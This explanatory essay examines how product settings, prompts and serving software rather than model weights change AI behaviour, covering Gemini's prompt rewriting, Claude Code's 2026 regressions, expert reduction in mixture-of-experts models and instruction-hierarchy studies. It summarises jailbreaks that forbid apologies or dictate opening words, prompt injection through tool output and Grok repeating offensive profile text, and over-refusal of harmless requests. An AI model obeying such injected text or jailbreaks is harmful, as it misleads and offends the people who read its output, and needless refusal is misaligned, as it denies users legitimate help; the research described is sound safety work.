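Such bias is hard to measure precisely. Luccioni, Mitchell and colleagues point out in *Stable Bias* that the usual definitions of diversity rest on the social categories of living people. A person in a generated picture has no actual ethnicity, so researchers can only judge by appearance. That matters little when all 20 pictures look alike, but it makes small differences between models hard to interpret.

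OpenAI tried to correct this bias outside the weights well before Google did. *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, published in July 2022, describes a new technique applied "at the system level" when a request described a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". In OpenAI's internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the technique was applied. OpenAI did not explain what the technique did, but according to the Australian Academy of the Humanities' *Black Nazis, Asian Vikings & the white paranoia that haunts generative AI*, it added words such as "African", "Asian" or "Latin" to the user's request.

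The condition that OpenAI published already allowed the error Gemini later made. "Pope" and "Founding Father" leave race and gender unstated, just as "firefighter" does, so a rule that checks only for stated attributes treats all three alike. OpenAI's figure measured whether people noticed more diversity, not whether the diversity made sense for the request, so it could not have revealed this problem.

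The practice continued with DALL-E 3, which OpenAI connected to ChatGPT in autumn 2023. Platformer's author noticed then that ChatGPT was adding gender and racial diversity to requests. Meta, like Google, got the exceptions wrong. Baum and Villasenor note that its image generator, Imagine, also drew criticism for racially diverse pictures of the Founding Fathers.

### Does rewriting remove a bias or hide it?

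Rewriting hides a trained bias. The old associations stay in the image model's weights and come back whenever the added words are missing.

Baum and Villasenor's tests of DALL-E 3 show this happening, because they could read the rewritten requests. When they asked for "a group of rich people", the rewriter often changed this to "a diverse group", and slightly fewer than half of 20 pictures showed some diversity. The rewriter added nothing about diversity when they asked for just "rich people", and the pictures generally lacked it. The phrase "a group of" seemed to trigger the correction, although it is a poor guide to whether a request needs correcting.

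The rewriter can also add stereotypes. In one typical case, it expanded "a successful person" into a description of someone in a tailored suit in an office high above a city. The resulting images showed young white men. Those traits came from the image model, since the description didn't specify ethnicity, sex or age, but the suit and the office came from the rewriter, which is also a trained model with its own associations.

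Mitchell told The Washington Post that companies should concentrate on the training data instead of corrections made after training. If that worked, companies would not need to catch each biased request as it arrived, but they would have to filter or rebalance billions of images and captions. Filtering can also introduce bias. In *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, OpenAI reported that models trained on data it had filtered for safety sometimes drew more men and fewer women than models trained on the original data, so it had to develop another technique to counteract this. Buying better data is possible but expensive. Adobe paid photographers to shoot thousands of pictures for its Firefly image generator, and Platformer doubted that other companies would want to do the same.

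Another argument for rewriting prompts, besides cost, is that a chatbot usually doesn't know who is using it or whom the user expects to see, so varying the people across a set of four pictures makes it more likely that one will suit. Raghavan made this point about requests for football players or someone walking a dog. Better training data would not fully solve the problem, because the right mix of people depends on the request. As Baum and Villasenor observe, realistic street scenes in Reykjavik and Tokyo should show different populations.

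A language model is in principle well placed to distinguish historical fact from stereotype, because it has learned from a great deal of history. Developers could instruct it to vary people only where the request leaves their identity open. An image model, by contrast, learns to associate "Founding Father" with white men in the same way it learns to associate "successful person" with white men, and nothing in its weights marks the first as a fact and the second as a stereotype. A blanket rule to vary people overrides both associations. Gemini's failure is therefore better evidence against blanket rules than against rewriting prompts in general.

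Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, took a similar view. He told Platformer that Google's intervention "wasn't exactly elegant" but that the problem could be solved with a lot of work, for which the staff had probably lacked resources and time. According to the LessWrong essay, Mitchell proposed following the user's intent by giving historical pictures to someone who wants history, an invented past to someone who wants that, and a sensible default to everyone else. She still preferred better training data where developers could manage it. The essay adds that Gemini had access to users' locations and could have taken them into account if the concern was serving a worldwide audience.

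Showing users the rewritten text would also have helped, because they could have deleted the added words. Developers who use Google's later Imagen models can switch the rewriter off, and one version of it lets them see and edit the rewritten text before an image is drawn.

Google could have ended the false pictures by deleting the rewriting step, but users would then have received whatever stereotypes Imagen 2 had learned. The episode is harder to classify than February's change to Grok, which could in principle be fully repaired by removing a line, because Gemini's product layer created a new failure while suppressing an old one. Google therefore needed a better correction. Jack Krawczyk, its product lead for Gemini, indicated this before the pause when he wrote that the company would keep reflecting its global user base for open-ended requests.

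### What came back in August

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised staff "structural changes", updated product guidelines, a better launch process and more testing, according to Michigan Public. Google later announced in *New in Gemini*, which 9to5Google (2024) covered on August 28, that Gemini would again generate images of people, using a new image model, Imagen 3. The feature would start rolling out over the following days to paying subscribers, in English first. Gemini would not draw photorealistic, identifiable individuals or children.

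Google credited technical improvements, better evaluation sets, clear product principles and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. It had also claimed "extensive adversarial testing and red teaming" in *New and better ways to create images with Imagen 2*, when it launched Imagen 2 in Bard. There it listed safeguards against violent, offensive and sexual content and pictures of named people, but did not mention historical accuracy.

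Google did not say in its August announcement whether Gemini still rewrote requests to vary the people in them. It had also replaced the image model, so outsiders could not tell how much of any improvement came from a better rule and how much from new weights. Google has since replaced the two-model design and now builds its main image models, presented in Google DeepMind's *Nano Banana*, on Gemini itself.

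## Which other product settings can bring failures back?

For about six weeks in the spring of 2026, programmers complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had gotten worse. Claude Code consists of a Claude model and the harness that runs it. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, attributes the complaints to three changes in the harness and its settings, only one of which was an instruction.

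| Change | Active in 2026 | Models affected | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Anthropic raised the default again |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | New release of the program |
| Prompt line limiting the length of answers | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Anthropic removed the line |

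The changes also affected two related products, the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork. They did not affect the API or the model weights, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026).

### Less reasoning by default

Claude models can write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This reasoning becomes part of the input x, so a model that reasons for longer has more to draw on when it writes its answer. The answer is usually better, but it takes longer and uses more of the user's allowance. Claude Code has an effort setting that lets users choose how much reasoning they want, and the harness sends this setting to the model's API.

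When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February, it set the default effort to high. Users complained that the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results on most tasks but was much faster and avoided the occasional very long waits. On March 4 the company made medium the default and explained why in a message inside the program.

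Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. They could return to high effort with one command, and Anthropic added a startup notice and a visible effort selector to remind them, but most stayed on medium. On April 7, the company reversed its decision, which it later called "the wrong tradeoff".

Unlike the bug that followed, this change was deliberate. Anthropic knowingly accepted slightly worse results in return for speed, and it told users about the change at the time. It also wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models. That can be true only if "models" excludes settings like this one. Users who get worse answers have little reason to care whether the weights or the default setting caused them.

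### Reasoning that kept disappearing

A language model keeps no memory between calls, so the harness resends the conversation each time. The conversation normally includes Claude's earlier reasoning, which lets Claude see why it made an edit or ran a command.

Processing a long conversation takes a lot of computation, so Anthropic's servers keep a processed copy, called a cache, and reuse it if the next request begins with the same text. They discard the cache after a period of inactivity, so a user who returns to an old session must wait while the servers process everything again. On March 26, Anthropic tried to reduce this reprocessing. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, the harness would delete the old reasoning once and then go back to sending the full history.

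The harness deleted Claude's earlier reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session, because each request set the API to keep only the latest block. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, that message started a new turn, and Claude lost even the reasoning behind its current task.

Suppose Claude has decided not to rename a function because an older program still calls it by its original name. The user returns from lunch and asks for some tidying up. A few turns later, the conversation still shows which files Claude opened and edited, but no longer includes its reason for leaving the function alone. Claude might rename it, or search the same files again to rediscover the reason. Users did report forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools.

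The bug also undid the saving the change was meant to bring. Deleting reasoning altered the text of the next request, so it no longer matched the cached copy and the servers had to process more from scratch. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

Of the three changes, this one best fits the definition of a reintroduced failure. Without a record of its reasoning, a model tends to forget and repeat itself. Keeping the record in the input had prevented this until the bug removed it. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on April 10.

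### A limit on words

Opus 4.7 tends to write at length. According to Anthropic, this makes it better at hard problems but also uses more tokens. While preparing Claude Code for the new model, staff added a line to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words, and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic released the change with Opus 4.7 on April 16, after several weeks of internal testing.

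Anthropic wrote the line while preparing for Opus 4.7, but the line also applied to Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt to measure their effects, using a broader set of tests than before. One test showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus models. Anthropic removed the line in its April 20 release.

A drop of 3 percent on one test is modest evidence. Anthropic did not name the test or say how much the result varied between runs. It also wrote that the line caused harm "in combination with other prompt changes", so the line might have done less harm on its own. Still, the line could plausibly cause harm because the sentences a model writes between tool calls become part of its input, and some of them may be useful, such as notes on what a failed command ruled out. A limit of 25 words could cut such notes short.

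### Why the three changes looked like one decline

The changes affected different people at different times. In mid-March, anyone on the default setting got less reasoning. By the end of the month, someone who left a session open over lunch could have had a forgetful agent as well, while a colleague who had raised the effort setting and always started fresh sessions would have noticed neither problem. On April 17, both would have received shorter messages. To anyone reading complaints online, this would have looked like one product getting worse inconsistently.

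The gaps between the changes added to the confusion. None of the three was active in the latest release from April 10 to April 16, so someone who noticed an improvement that week and a new problem the next could easily have assumed that the old problem had come back.

Anthropic began investigating the reports in early March but at first could not distinguish them from ordinary user feedback, and neither its tests nor its staff's use reproduced the problems. It published its explanation about seven weeks after the first change. When critics accused the company of not being open about the decline, it told Fortune (2026) that it had fully documented the causes and had already shipped the fixes. It also reset all subscribers' usage limits on April 23.

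Claude Code gave people worse help with programming, but this was not a safety failure. Anthropic did not report that it had done anything dangerous or forbidden. The mechanism still matters for safety because an agent can also use its reasoning to avoid harm. If an agent has worked out that a folder holds the only copy of someone's data, and the harness then deletes that reasoning, its input may contain nothing to stop it from clearing the folder later. At a lower effort setting, the agent might never work this out.

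### Faults in the serving software

Claude Code's problems in 2026 came from what the harness sent to the model. A model can also produce bad answers when its weights and input are correct but the software that runs it malfunctions. This happened to several Claude models in August and September 2025.

Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a public incident report, first listed two bugs. One degraded a small percentage of requests to Sonnet 4 from August 5 to September 4, and worsened on August 29. The other affected some requests to Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 from August 26 to September 5. A few days later, Anthropic added Opus 3 to the list of models affected by the second bug. Unlike the 2026 changes, these bugs affected developers using the API as well as people using the Claude app and Claude Code.

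InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes the three faults found by the full investigation. One sent requests to the wrong servers, affecting 16 percent of requests to Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. Another corrupted the models' output. The third was a bug in a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a particular chip. Anthropic ran Claude on three hardware platforms, so the same weights could give good answers on one set of machines and bad ones on another.

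The software that picks each token can also cause failures. If it makes an error, the answer can include a word that the model considered very unlikely, and that word can influence every later one. To the user, the model seems to have started writing nonsense, although its weights have not changed.

Many users suspected that Anthropic was secretly serving them a worse product to save money. In its postmortem, which Willison quotes, Anthropic denied ever lowering quality because of demand, time of day or server load, and blamed the bugs alone. Willison welcomed the detail but thought the company's reputation for reliability had suffered.

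### Running less of the network

The clearest evidence that a serving setting can weaken safety comes from models that run only part of their network for each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain a set of smaller networks called experts. A small component called a router gives each expert a score for the current token, and only the experts with the highest scores run. If h is the model's internal representation of the token, the experts' combined output is

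y(h) = Σ wᵢ fᵢ(h),

where fᵢ is the calculation that expert i performs, wᵢ is the weight the router gives it, and the sum covers only the k experts with the highest scores. In Qwen1.5-MoE, for example, each such layer has 60 of these experts and normally runs 4 of them, along with one shared expert that always runs.

Running fewer experts makes a model faster, and an operator can make this change with one line of configuration in vLLM and llama.cpp, two widely used serving programs. *You Only Need 2/3 of the Chosen Experts* (Chen et al., 2026) recommends keeping about two thirds of the experts a model normally runs, because accuracy hardly suffers. *SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa et al., 2026) tests whether models running fewer experts still refuse harmful requests.

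The researchers gave nine openly available models 472 harmful requests. They sent each request on its own and inside each of two jailbreaks, texts meant to stop a model from refusing. One jailbreak forbade apologies and disclaimers, and the other dictated the opening words of the answer. A separate model, Llama Guard 3, judged whether each response was harmful.

The most dramatic result is one of the least informative, because the setting that produced it broke the model. Qwen3-30B gave harmful responses to 1.27 percent of the plain requests with its usual eight experts and 31.57 percent with only two. But 67 of the 147 responses that changed from safe to harmful were garbled, meaning that more than half of their three-word sequences were repeats. A second judging model found an increase of only 1.48 percentage points. Qwen3-30B's score on a test of school mathematics also fell from about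 93 percent to 3 percent, so no sensible operator would use this setting. With six experts, about the number Chen and colleagues would recommend, the model answered no more of the plain requests than it did with eight.

Qwen1.5-MoE provides better evidence. When Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues reduced its experts from four to three and used the jailbreak that forbids apologies, harmful responses rose from 46.6 to 65.0 percent. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 58.2 to 57.6. The second judging model found a similar increase in harmful responses. Human annotators, who did not know which setting produced each response, found an increase of 13.6 points when they counted only clearly harmful answers.

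An operator who checked only accuracy would have thought this setting was safe. A compressed version of Qwen1.5-MoE lost more accuracy but gave fewer harmful responses to the same jailbreak, so general damage to the model doesn't explain the result.

The effect varied widely between models. Under the same jailbreak, cutting to about two thirds of the experts raised harmful responses by 9.5 points in OLMoE and 6.6 points in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, though the human annotators found a smaller and uncertain increase for the latter. The other six models showed no significant increase, and two of them, including Qwen3-30B, became safer. Qwen1.5-MoE did not become more compliant overall when requests came without a jailbreak. Cutting experts seems to have made some weak refusals easier to overcome without removing refusal altogether.

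The weights wᵢ are part of the explanation. Suppose a router gives four experts weights of 0.2, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05, which add up to 0.5. If the operator drops the last expert, the total falls to 0.45 and the experts contribute less to the layer's output. Some models rescale the remaining weights to keep the total constant. All five models that don't rescale gave significantly more harmful responses to the jailbreak at some reduced number of experts. Of the four that rescale, only Qwen3-30B gave significantly more, and only at the two-expert setting that broke it.

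The decision to refuse also comes early in a response. On Qwen1.5-MoE, 92 of the 101 answers that became harmful already differed from the original model's answer at the first token. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues therefore ran all the usual experts while the model read the prompt and wrote its first eight tokens, and fewer experts after that. On all three affected models, this kept the rate of harmful responses within 1.3 points of the original model's and preserved at least 85 percent of the gain in speed at small and medium workloads. But when a jailbreak prompt dictated the opening words of the answer, another model, Ling-lite, gave harmful responses even more often with this protection than with fewer experts throughout.

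The results show that one line of configuration can bring back behaviour that safety training had made less common. The largest model in the study had 57 billion parameters, and whether any company has weakened a commercial chatbot this way remains unknown from these results. The number of active experts is also hard to classify. Under the legal definition that Sun and colleagues proposed, a model includes the architecture that uses its parameters, which could cover this number. But an operator can change it without retraining the model, so here it counts as a product setting.

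### Text the product gathers by itself

Users can also trigger a failure without any change by the operator if the product passes their text to the model. On August 11, 2026, Grok posted violent language on X, along with false and offensive claims about Elon Musk. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Rants* (2026), users had found that Grok would repeat such text if they put it in their profiles.

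Grok blamed a "prompt-injection glitch" for a false accusation, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026). In a prompt injection, a model follows instructions in text it should only read, such as a web page. That explanation fits only loosely, because users had asked Grok to repeat the text and it may have just done what they asked. Grok's explanations of its own behaviour were also unreliable in 2025. Safeguards may have failed to stop it because a request to repeat a profile looks harmless and the offensive part arrives separately.

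This was worse than a rude profile because Grok posted the words under its name. Readers who saw only the reply could take it for Grok's own statement, especially since Musk has promoted the chatbot as a "maximum truth-seeking" AI.

xAI could prevent this particular trick without retraining by keeping profile text out of Grok's input, but Grok would then be less able to answer questions about who a user is. It could instead mark the text as a quotation from a stranger, or check replies for abuse before posting them. In July 2025, xAI deleted the instructions that had made Grok imitate hostile threads, but strangers could still write part of what the model read.

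## How can a few added lines change what a model does?

The probabilities that a language model calculates for each token also determine the probability of a whole reply, written

p(reply | system prompt, conversation; weights).

Editing the system prompt changes part of the model's input and leaves its weights unchanged, but it can still make a very rare reply common if the model could already produce it.

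Small changes in token probabilities can have a large effect because the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose a new instruction makes every token of a 40-token reply 10.5 percent more likely. The whole reply becomes about 54 times more likely, because 1.105⁴⁰ ≈ 54. Real instructions don't change every token's probability by the same proportion.

In *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) changed the wording of prompts while keeping one open model's weights and random seeds fixed. Prompts that sounded like an exam produced much longer reasoning, with little consistent gain in accuracy. Praise for caution reduced confident mistakes but increased hedging, while praise for competence produced shorter and riskier answers. Developers use the same effect deliberately. OpenAI, for example, offers ready-made prompt lines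 for GPT-6 Astra, which may stop to ask a question when the user expects it to carry on.

### The arithmetic of a rare reply

The effect of an added line is easier to follow in log-odds. If a reply has probability p, its odds are p/(1 − p), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of those odds. A reply with a probability of 50 percent has log-odds of 0, and less likely replies have negative log-odds.

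Suppose the chance of an objectionable reply is 1 in 10,000, which corresponds to log-odds of about −9.21. If a new line in the system prompt adds 4 to the log-odds, they rise to −5.21, and the probability becomes 1/(1 + e^5.21), or about 0.54 percent. Out of 100,000 replies, about 543 would then be objectionable instead of 10.

The same line does far more damage when the reply was already fairly likely. If a hostile thread has raised the chance to 5 percent, adding 4 to the log-odds raises it to 74 percent. This may be part of why the three lines xAI blamed in July 2025 did so much harm in hostile threads.

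The example assumes that the line adds the same amount everywhere, which real instructions need not do. But Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, found that this kind of addition describes some models well. They gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 example exchanges in which the assistant answered yes-or-no questions as, say, a psychopath would, and then asked it a new question. They also pushed the model's internal activity directly towards the same persona. Their equation for the log-odds of an answer that fits the persona was

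log-odds = b + a·m + γN^(1−α),

where b is the model's starting tendency, m is the strength of the push, N is the number of examples, and a, γ and α are constants fitted to the data. The equation's predictions for settings it had not been fitted to correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities.

This sum gives an S-shaped curve when plotted as a probability. The first examples hardly change the answers, a few more change them abruptly, and later ones have little effect. A model near the steep part of the curve can therefore switch behaviour after a small addition to its context. In their main comparisons, Bigelow and colleagues tested only models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They also added example conversations instead of system prompts, so the evidence for instructions is indirect.

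Anyone who can read a model's probabilities can measure what a system prompt adds. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) uses a formula that compares two replies, A and B, to the same input x, with and without a system prompt s:

shift = [log p(A | x, s) − log p(B | x, s)] − [log p(A | x) − log p(B | x)].

A positive shift means that the prompt favours A.

A shift of 4 would be large for an ordinary instruction. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) tested 13 models with 72 short system prompts, each an instruction for one kind of behaviour, such as refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification. The prompts multiplied the odds of the intended behaviour by between 1.27 and 7.48, a shift of about 0.2 to 2. In the invented example, a shift of 2 would produce about 74 objectionable replies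 in 100,000, compared with 543 for a shift of 4.

These figures are averages over many requests, and they compare each kind of prompt with the other kinds, not with no prompt. An instruction could have a much larger effect on particular requests. Nobody outside xAI can calculate the shift its three lines caused without the figures from its ablations.

### How training ranks instructions

Before post-training, a model treats a system prompt as more text to continue. Post-training teaches it to follow instructions and to rank them by role. In Codex, for example, system instructions come first, then the developer's, then the user's. AI developers call this ranking the instruction hierarchy. OpenAI ranks the output of tools, such as the text of a web page, below the user's messages.

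Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the ranking as a process of narrowing down. Let B₀ be the set of all possible replies and Cᵢ the set of replies that the source at rank i would accept. Starting from the top,

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any reply satisfies both, and otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁.

A lower-ranking instruction therefore applies only if the model can follow it without breaking a higher-ranking one. If the system prompt forbids revealing a PIN, the model should still answer in French when a user asks it to, but it should refuse to give the user the PIN.

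At OpenAI, Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini to follow this ranking by reinforcement learning, which rewards good replies:

1. They prepared high-ranking instructions that a short program could check, such as a requirement to include the word "kiwi".
2. A second model wrote a lower-ranking message meant to make GPT-5-Mini break the instruction, tried it out and revised it.
3. GPT-5-Mini produced several replies, and the program checked each one.
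4. The training algorithm adjusted the weights to make successful replies more likely.

They also included harmless requests that looked forbidden, and counted refusals of these as failures. Without these requests, the model learned to refuse too much, so its helpfulness score on safety tests fell from 0.773 to 0.613.

Checking replies with a program avoids a problem with AI judges. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) found that judge models often preferred replies that obeyed the user and broke the system prompt. On a set of tests with many such conflicts, most judges did worse than random guessing. A developer who used these judges to assign rewards could train a model to put the user's instructions above the system prompt. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) describes a related training method in which Claude rewrote half of the user prompts to conflict with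 the system prompt. The model being trained had to work out whether there was a conflict, and still help with the parts of the request that the system prompt allowed.

Guo and colleagues' training raised GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 tests from 84.1 to 94.1 percent. People who could keep revising their attacks succeeded on 36.2 percent of tasks before the training and 11.7 percent after. The trained model also made better use of a safety policy in its system prompt, and its rate of unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6 to 0.7 percent.

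But the hierarchy ranks instructions by where they come from, whether or not they are wise. Training a model to follow good system prompts more closely will plausibly make it follow bad ones more closely too, unless other training stops it. An employee's unauthorized edit, like the one to Grok in May 2025, still has the operator's authority. The hierarchy also does little to resolve conflicts between two lines in the same system prompt, since both have the same rank.

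### How reliably models follow the ranking

*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 499 conflicts between a system prompt and a user, running each test five times. On average, the models followed the system prompt's rule 84.6 percent of the time, but GPT 5.4 did so 98.3 percent of the time and Qwen 3 235B only 60.4 percent. Models stayed within permitted topics and attitudes in 93.8 percent of tests, but obeyed a complete ban on using tools in only 53.2 percent.

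The researchers also varied the system prompt. In some tests where users tried to override the rule, the researchers added clauses telling the model to ignore such attempts. In other tests, the attack was hidden in a tool's output, and the researchers added a detailed warning about such attacks. The table shows how often models resisted, in percent.

| Model | User attack, plain rule | User attack, strengthened rule | Tool attack, no warning | Tool attack, detailed warning |
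|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 98.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 99.5 |
| Grok 4.20 | 96.4 | 96.1 | 31.0 | 88.9 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 33.1 | 70.6 | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| Average of all 32 | 78.3 | 93.2 | 63.4 | 76.2 |

Adding a warning of a few lines nearly tripled Grok 4.20's resistance to attacks in tool output, a rise of about 2.9 in log-odds. The same warning had almost no effect on Qwen 3. An operator can't predict a line's effect from its wording, and a line that works on one model may fail on its successor.

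More forceful instructions don't always raise scores. When McCauley and colleagues also told models to refuse user attacks with specific wording, the average score fell from 93.2 to 85.0 percent. But this version of the test counted a reply as a failure if it followed the original rule without using that wording, so models may have broken the rule no more often than before.

Newer models do better on simple conflicts between instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.99 percent of attempts by users to override higher-ranking instructions. That figure comes from OpenAI's own automated attacks, and the company had used the same general approach to train the model.

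Models have much more trouble resolving conflicts between instructions when there are more levels of priority. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, labelled instructions within a single message with up to 12 levels. The leading models they tested, including GPT-5.4, completed only about 40 percent of 853 tasks correctly, although none of the instructions was a disguised attack. The scoring was strict, since breaking one instruction meant failing the whole task. Even so, changing only the notation for the priorities reduced the scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 by more than 8 percent. Agents in real products also collect instructions from many places, and each added instruction could conflict with any of the others.

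Some of these failures occur even though the model received the right instruction in the right place. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports that a model can internally give too much weight to the user's request.

### What system prompts change inside a model

In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) measured the internal effects of system prompts in 17 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They wrote 20 system prompts, four in each of five categories, and ran 100 general queries with each one and with no system prompt. The queries covered factual recall, reasoning, creative writing and following instructions.

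A model processes text in layers, and each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers called activations. For one query at one layer, let X be the table of activations without a system prompt and Y the table with one, after subtracting the average from each column. The researchers compared the two using a measure called centered kernel alignment (CKA):

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

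where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. Roughly speaking, this compares how the tokens relate to one another in the two tables. A score of 1 means that the pattern is the same, even if the whole table has been rotated or rescaled, and 0 means that the patterns have nothing in common.

Usama and Chang counted a layer as altered if its average score fell below 0.95. When they compared activations under identical prompts, the score averaged 0.997 with a standard deviation of 0.003. They describe the threshold as about 300 standard deviations below that average, but by their own figures it is about 16, which is still far beyond chance variation.

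The table gives the average share of layers altered in the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters.

| Type of prompt | Example | Layers altered |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | Answer as a Shakespearean actor | 50.3% |
| Format | Use only bullet points | 44.5% |
| Domain | Be a constitutional lawyer | 26.2% |
| Safety | Refuse requests about violence or hacking | 7.3% |
| Minimal | Be a helpful assistant | 4.9% |

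The difference between safety prompts and minimal prompts was not statistically significant. Personas and safety prompts both averaged about 14 or 15 tokens, so length doesn't explain the gap between them. The gap also appeared in larger models. In Llama 3.1 70B, personas altered 81.5 percent of layers and safety prompts altered 9.1 percent. In Qwen 2.5 72B, the figures were 33.0 and 5.1 percent.

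One of the four "safety" prompts was permissive and told the model that it had no restrictions. Its CKA scores followed nearly the same pattern across the layers as those of the restrictive prompts, with an average correlation of 0.997.

The safety instructions did reach the deeper layers. In the 14 smaller models, a simple classifier could identify a prompt's category from the activations at any layer with at least 85 percent accuracy, compared with about 21 percent for guessing. Usama and Chang concluded that models represent safety prompts internally, but that the prompts have only a shallow effect on processing. In their view, such prompts work as late filters, which would help explain why jailbreaks get past them.

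### Are safety prompts really shallow?

A simpler explanation for the small effect is the choice of queries. If someone asks for the capital of France, an instruction to refuse requests about violence should change almost nothing, whereas an instruction to answer as a Shakespearean actor should change nearly every word. Even a model that follows safety prompts perfectly would therefore answer general queries almost the same way with or without them. The study shows that safety prompts have little effect on general queries, but it doesn't measure their effect when someone asks for help with a crime.

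The similarity between restrictive and permissive prompts is weaker evidence than it looks. A correlation of 0.997 means that their effects rise and fall together from layer to layer, but it doesn't show that the effects have the same size or direction. Usama and Chang prove that, for small changes, CKA responds to the square of the change, so a push towards refusal and an equal push away from it can produce almost the same score. They also cite earlier work which found that a single direction in a model's activations controls refusal. If so, a change too small to bring CKA below 0.95 could still decide whether the model refuses.

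Researchers tested whether the layers most altered by a system prompt affect behaviour in 17 models. In each model, they replaced the activations in the five most altered layers with those from a run without a system prompt, then did the same for the five least altered layers. Replacing the activations in the most altered layers changed the output more in 16 of the 17 models. The test used ten coding queries and measured how much of each answer looked like code, so it shows that the altered layers matter for format, but not which layers matter for refusing.

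Evidence from harmful requests supports a narrower version of their conclusion. Gupta and Tanwisuth gave ten open models 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests, and asked whether system prompts made the models better at telling the two apart or only readier to refuse. They used two standard measures:

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

H is the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses, F is the share of safe requests it refuses, and z converts each share into a position on a bell curve. A higher d′ means the model is better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones, and a lower c means it refuses more readily.

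All 13 models, including three leading commercial models tested on smaller samples, were readier to refuse when the system prompt put refusing first than when it put answering first. The average c, which is lower when a model refuses more readily, was 0.553 with answering first and 0.302 with refusing first. Most differences in d′, which measures how well a model tells unsafe requests from safe ones, were small or inconsistent. For a model with a d′ of 2.4, close to the average, that drop in c would raise refusals of unsafe requests from about 74 to 82 percent and refusals of safe ones from about 4 to 7 percent.

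So safety prompts affect behaviour, mostly by moving the threshold for refusal. This fits the log-odds account, in which an instruction adds a similar amount to the log-odds of refusal across many requests. It also fits the idea of a small internal change, although Gupta and Tanwisuth did not examine the models' internals. Their results for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are based on only 28 to 30 requests per model. They also relied on an AI judge, whose labels matched a human rater's on 68.6 percent of 105 answers from these three models.

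Training may also affect whether safety prompts are shallow. Guo and colleagues found that a safety policy was much more effective after they trained GPT-5-Mini on which instructions take priority. Usama and Chang studied mostly models from 2024, and they caution against extending their results to much larger ones.

A better experiment would use pairs of harmful and harmless requests with similar wording, such as how to kill a person and how to kill a computer process. Each model would receive every request four times: with no system prompt, a restrictive one, a permissive one and a persona. Researchers would record the direction and size of the change in activations at each layer, and the chance of refusal. They would then replace the activations one layer at a time with those from the run without a system prompt, to see where the extra refusals disappear.

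If safety prompts are shallow, they should alter few layers even on harmful requests, and replacing activations in a few late layers should remove most of their effect. If the general queries caused the original result, safety prompts should alter many more layers on harmful requests than on harmless ones, and the extra refusals they cause should depend on layers throughout the model.

The researchers would also need to repeat the test with jailbreaks, because a shallow change isn't necessarily fragile. The claim that shallowness explains jailbreaks would be stronger if attacks most easily overcame the prompts that altered the fewest layers, after accounting for how much each prompt had initially raised refusals. Outsiders could run these tests on open models, but they would need the developer's help with a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra, because they can't read or replace its activations.

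## Was the fault in the instructions or in the weights?

In the week of Grok's antisemitic posts, twenty members of the US House of Representatives wrote to Elon Musk to ask where the posts had come from. They wrote that Grok readily produced Nazi ideology and rape fantasies once certain filters were gone, and asked why a reasonable observer shouldn't blame "biases or patterns embedded in its training data and model weights". *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Sound the Alarm Over Grok* (2025), published by Rep. Josh Gottheimer's office, includes the full letter. Lily Lim, xAI's head of legal affairs, replied in August that an unintended code update had caused the posts. "No alterations to model parameters, training data, or fine-tuning were involved," she wrote in a letter that Jewish Insider obtained.

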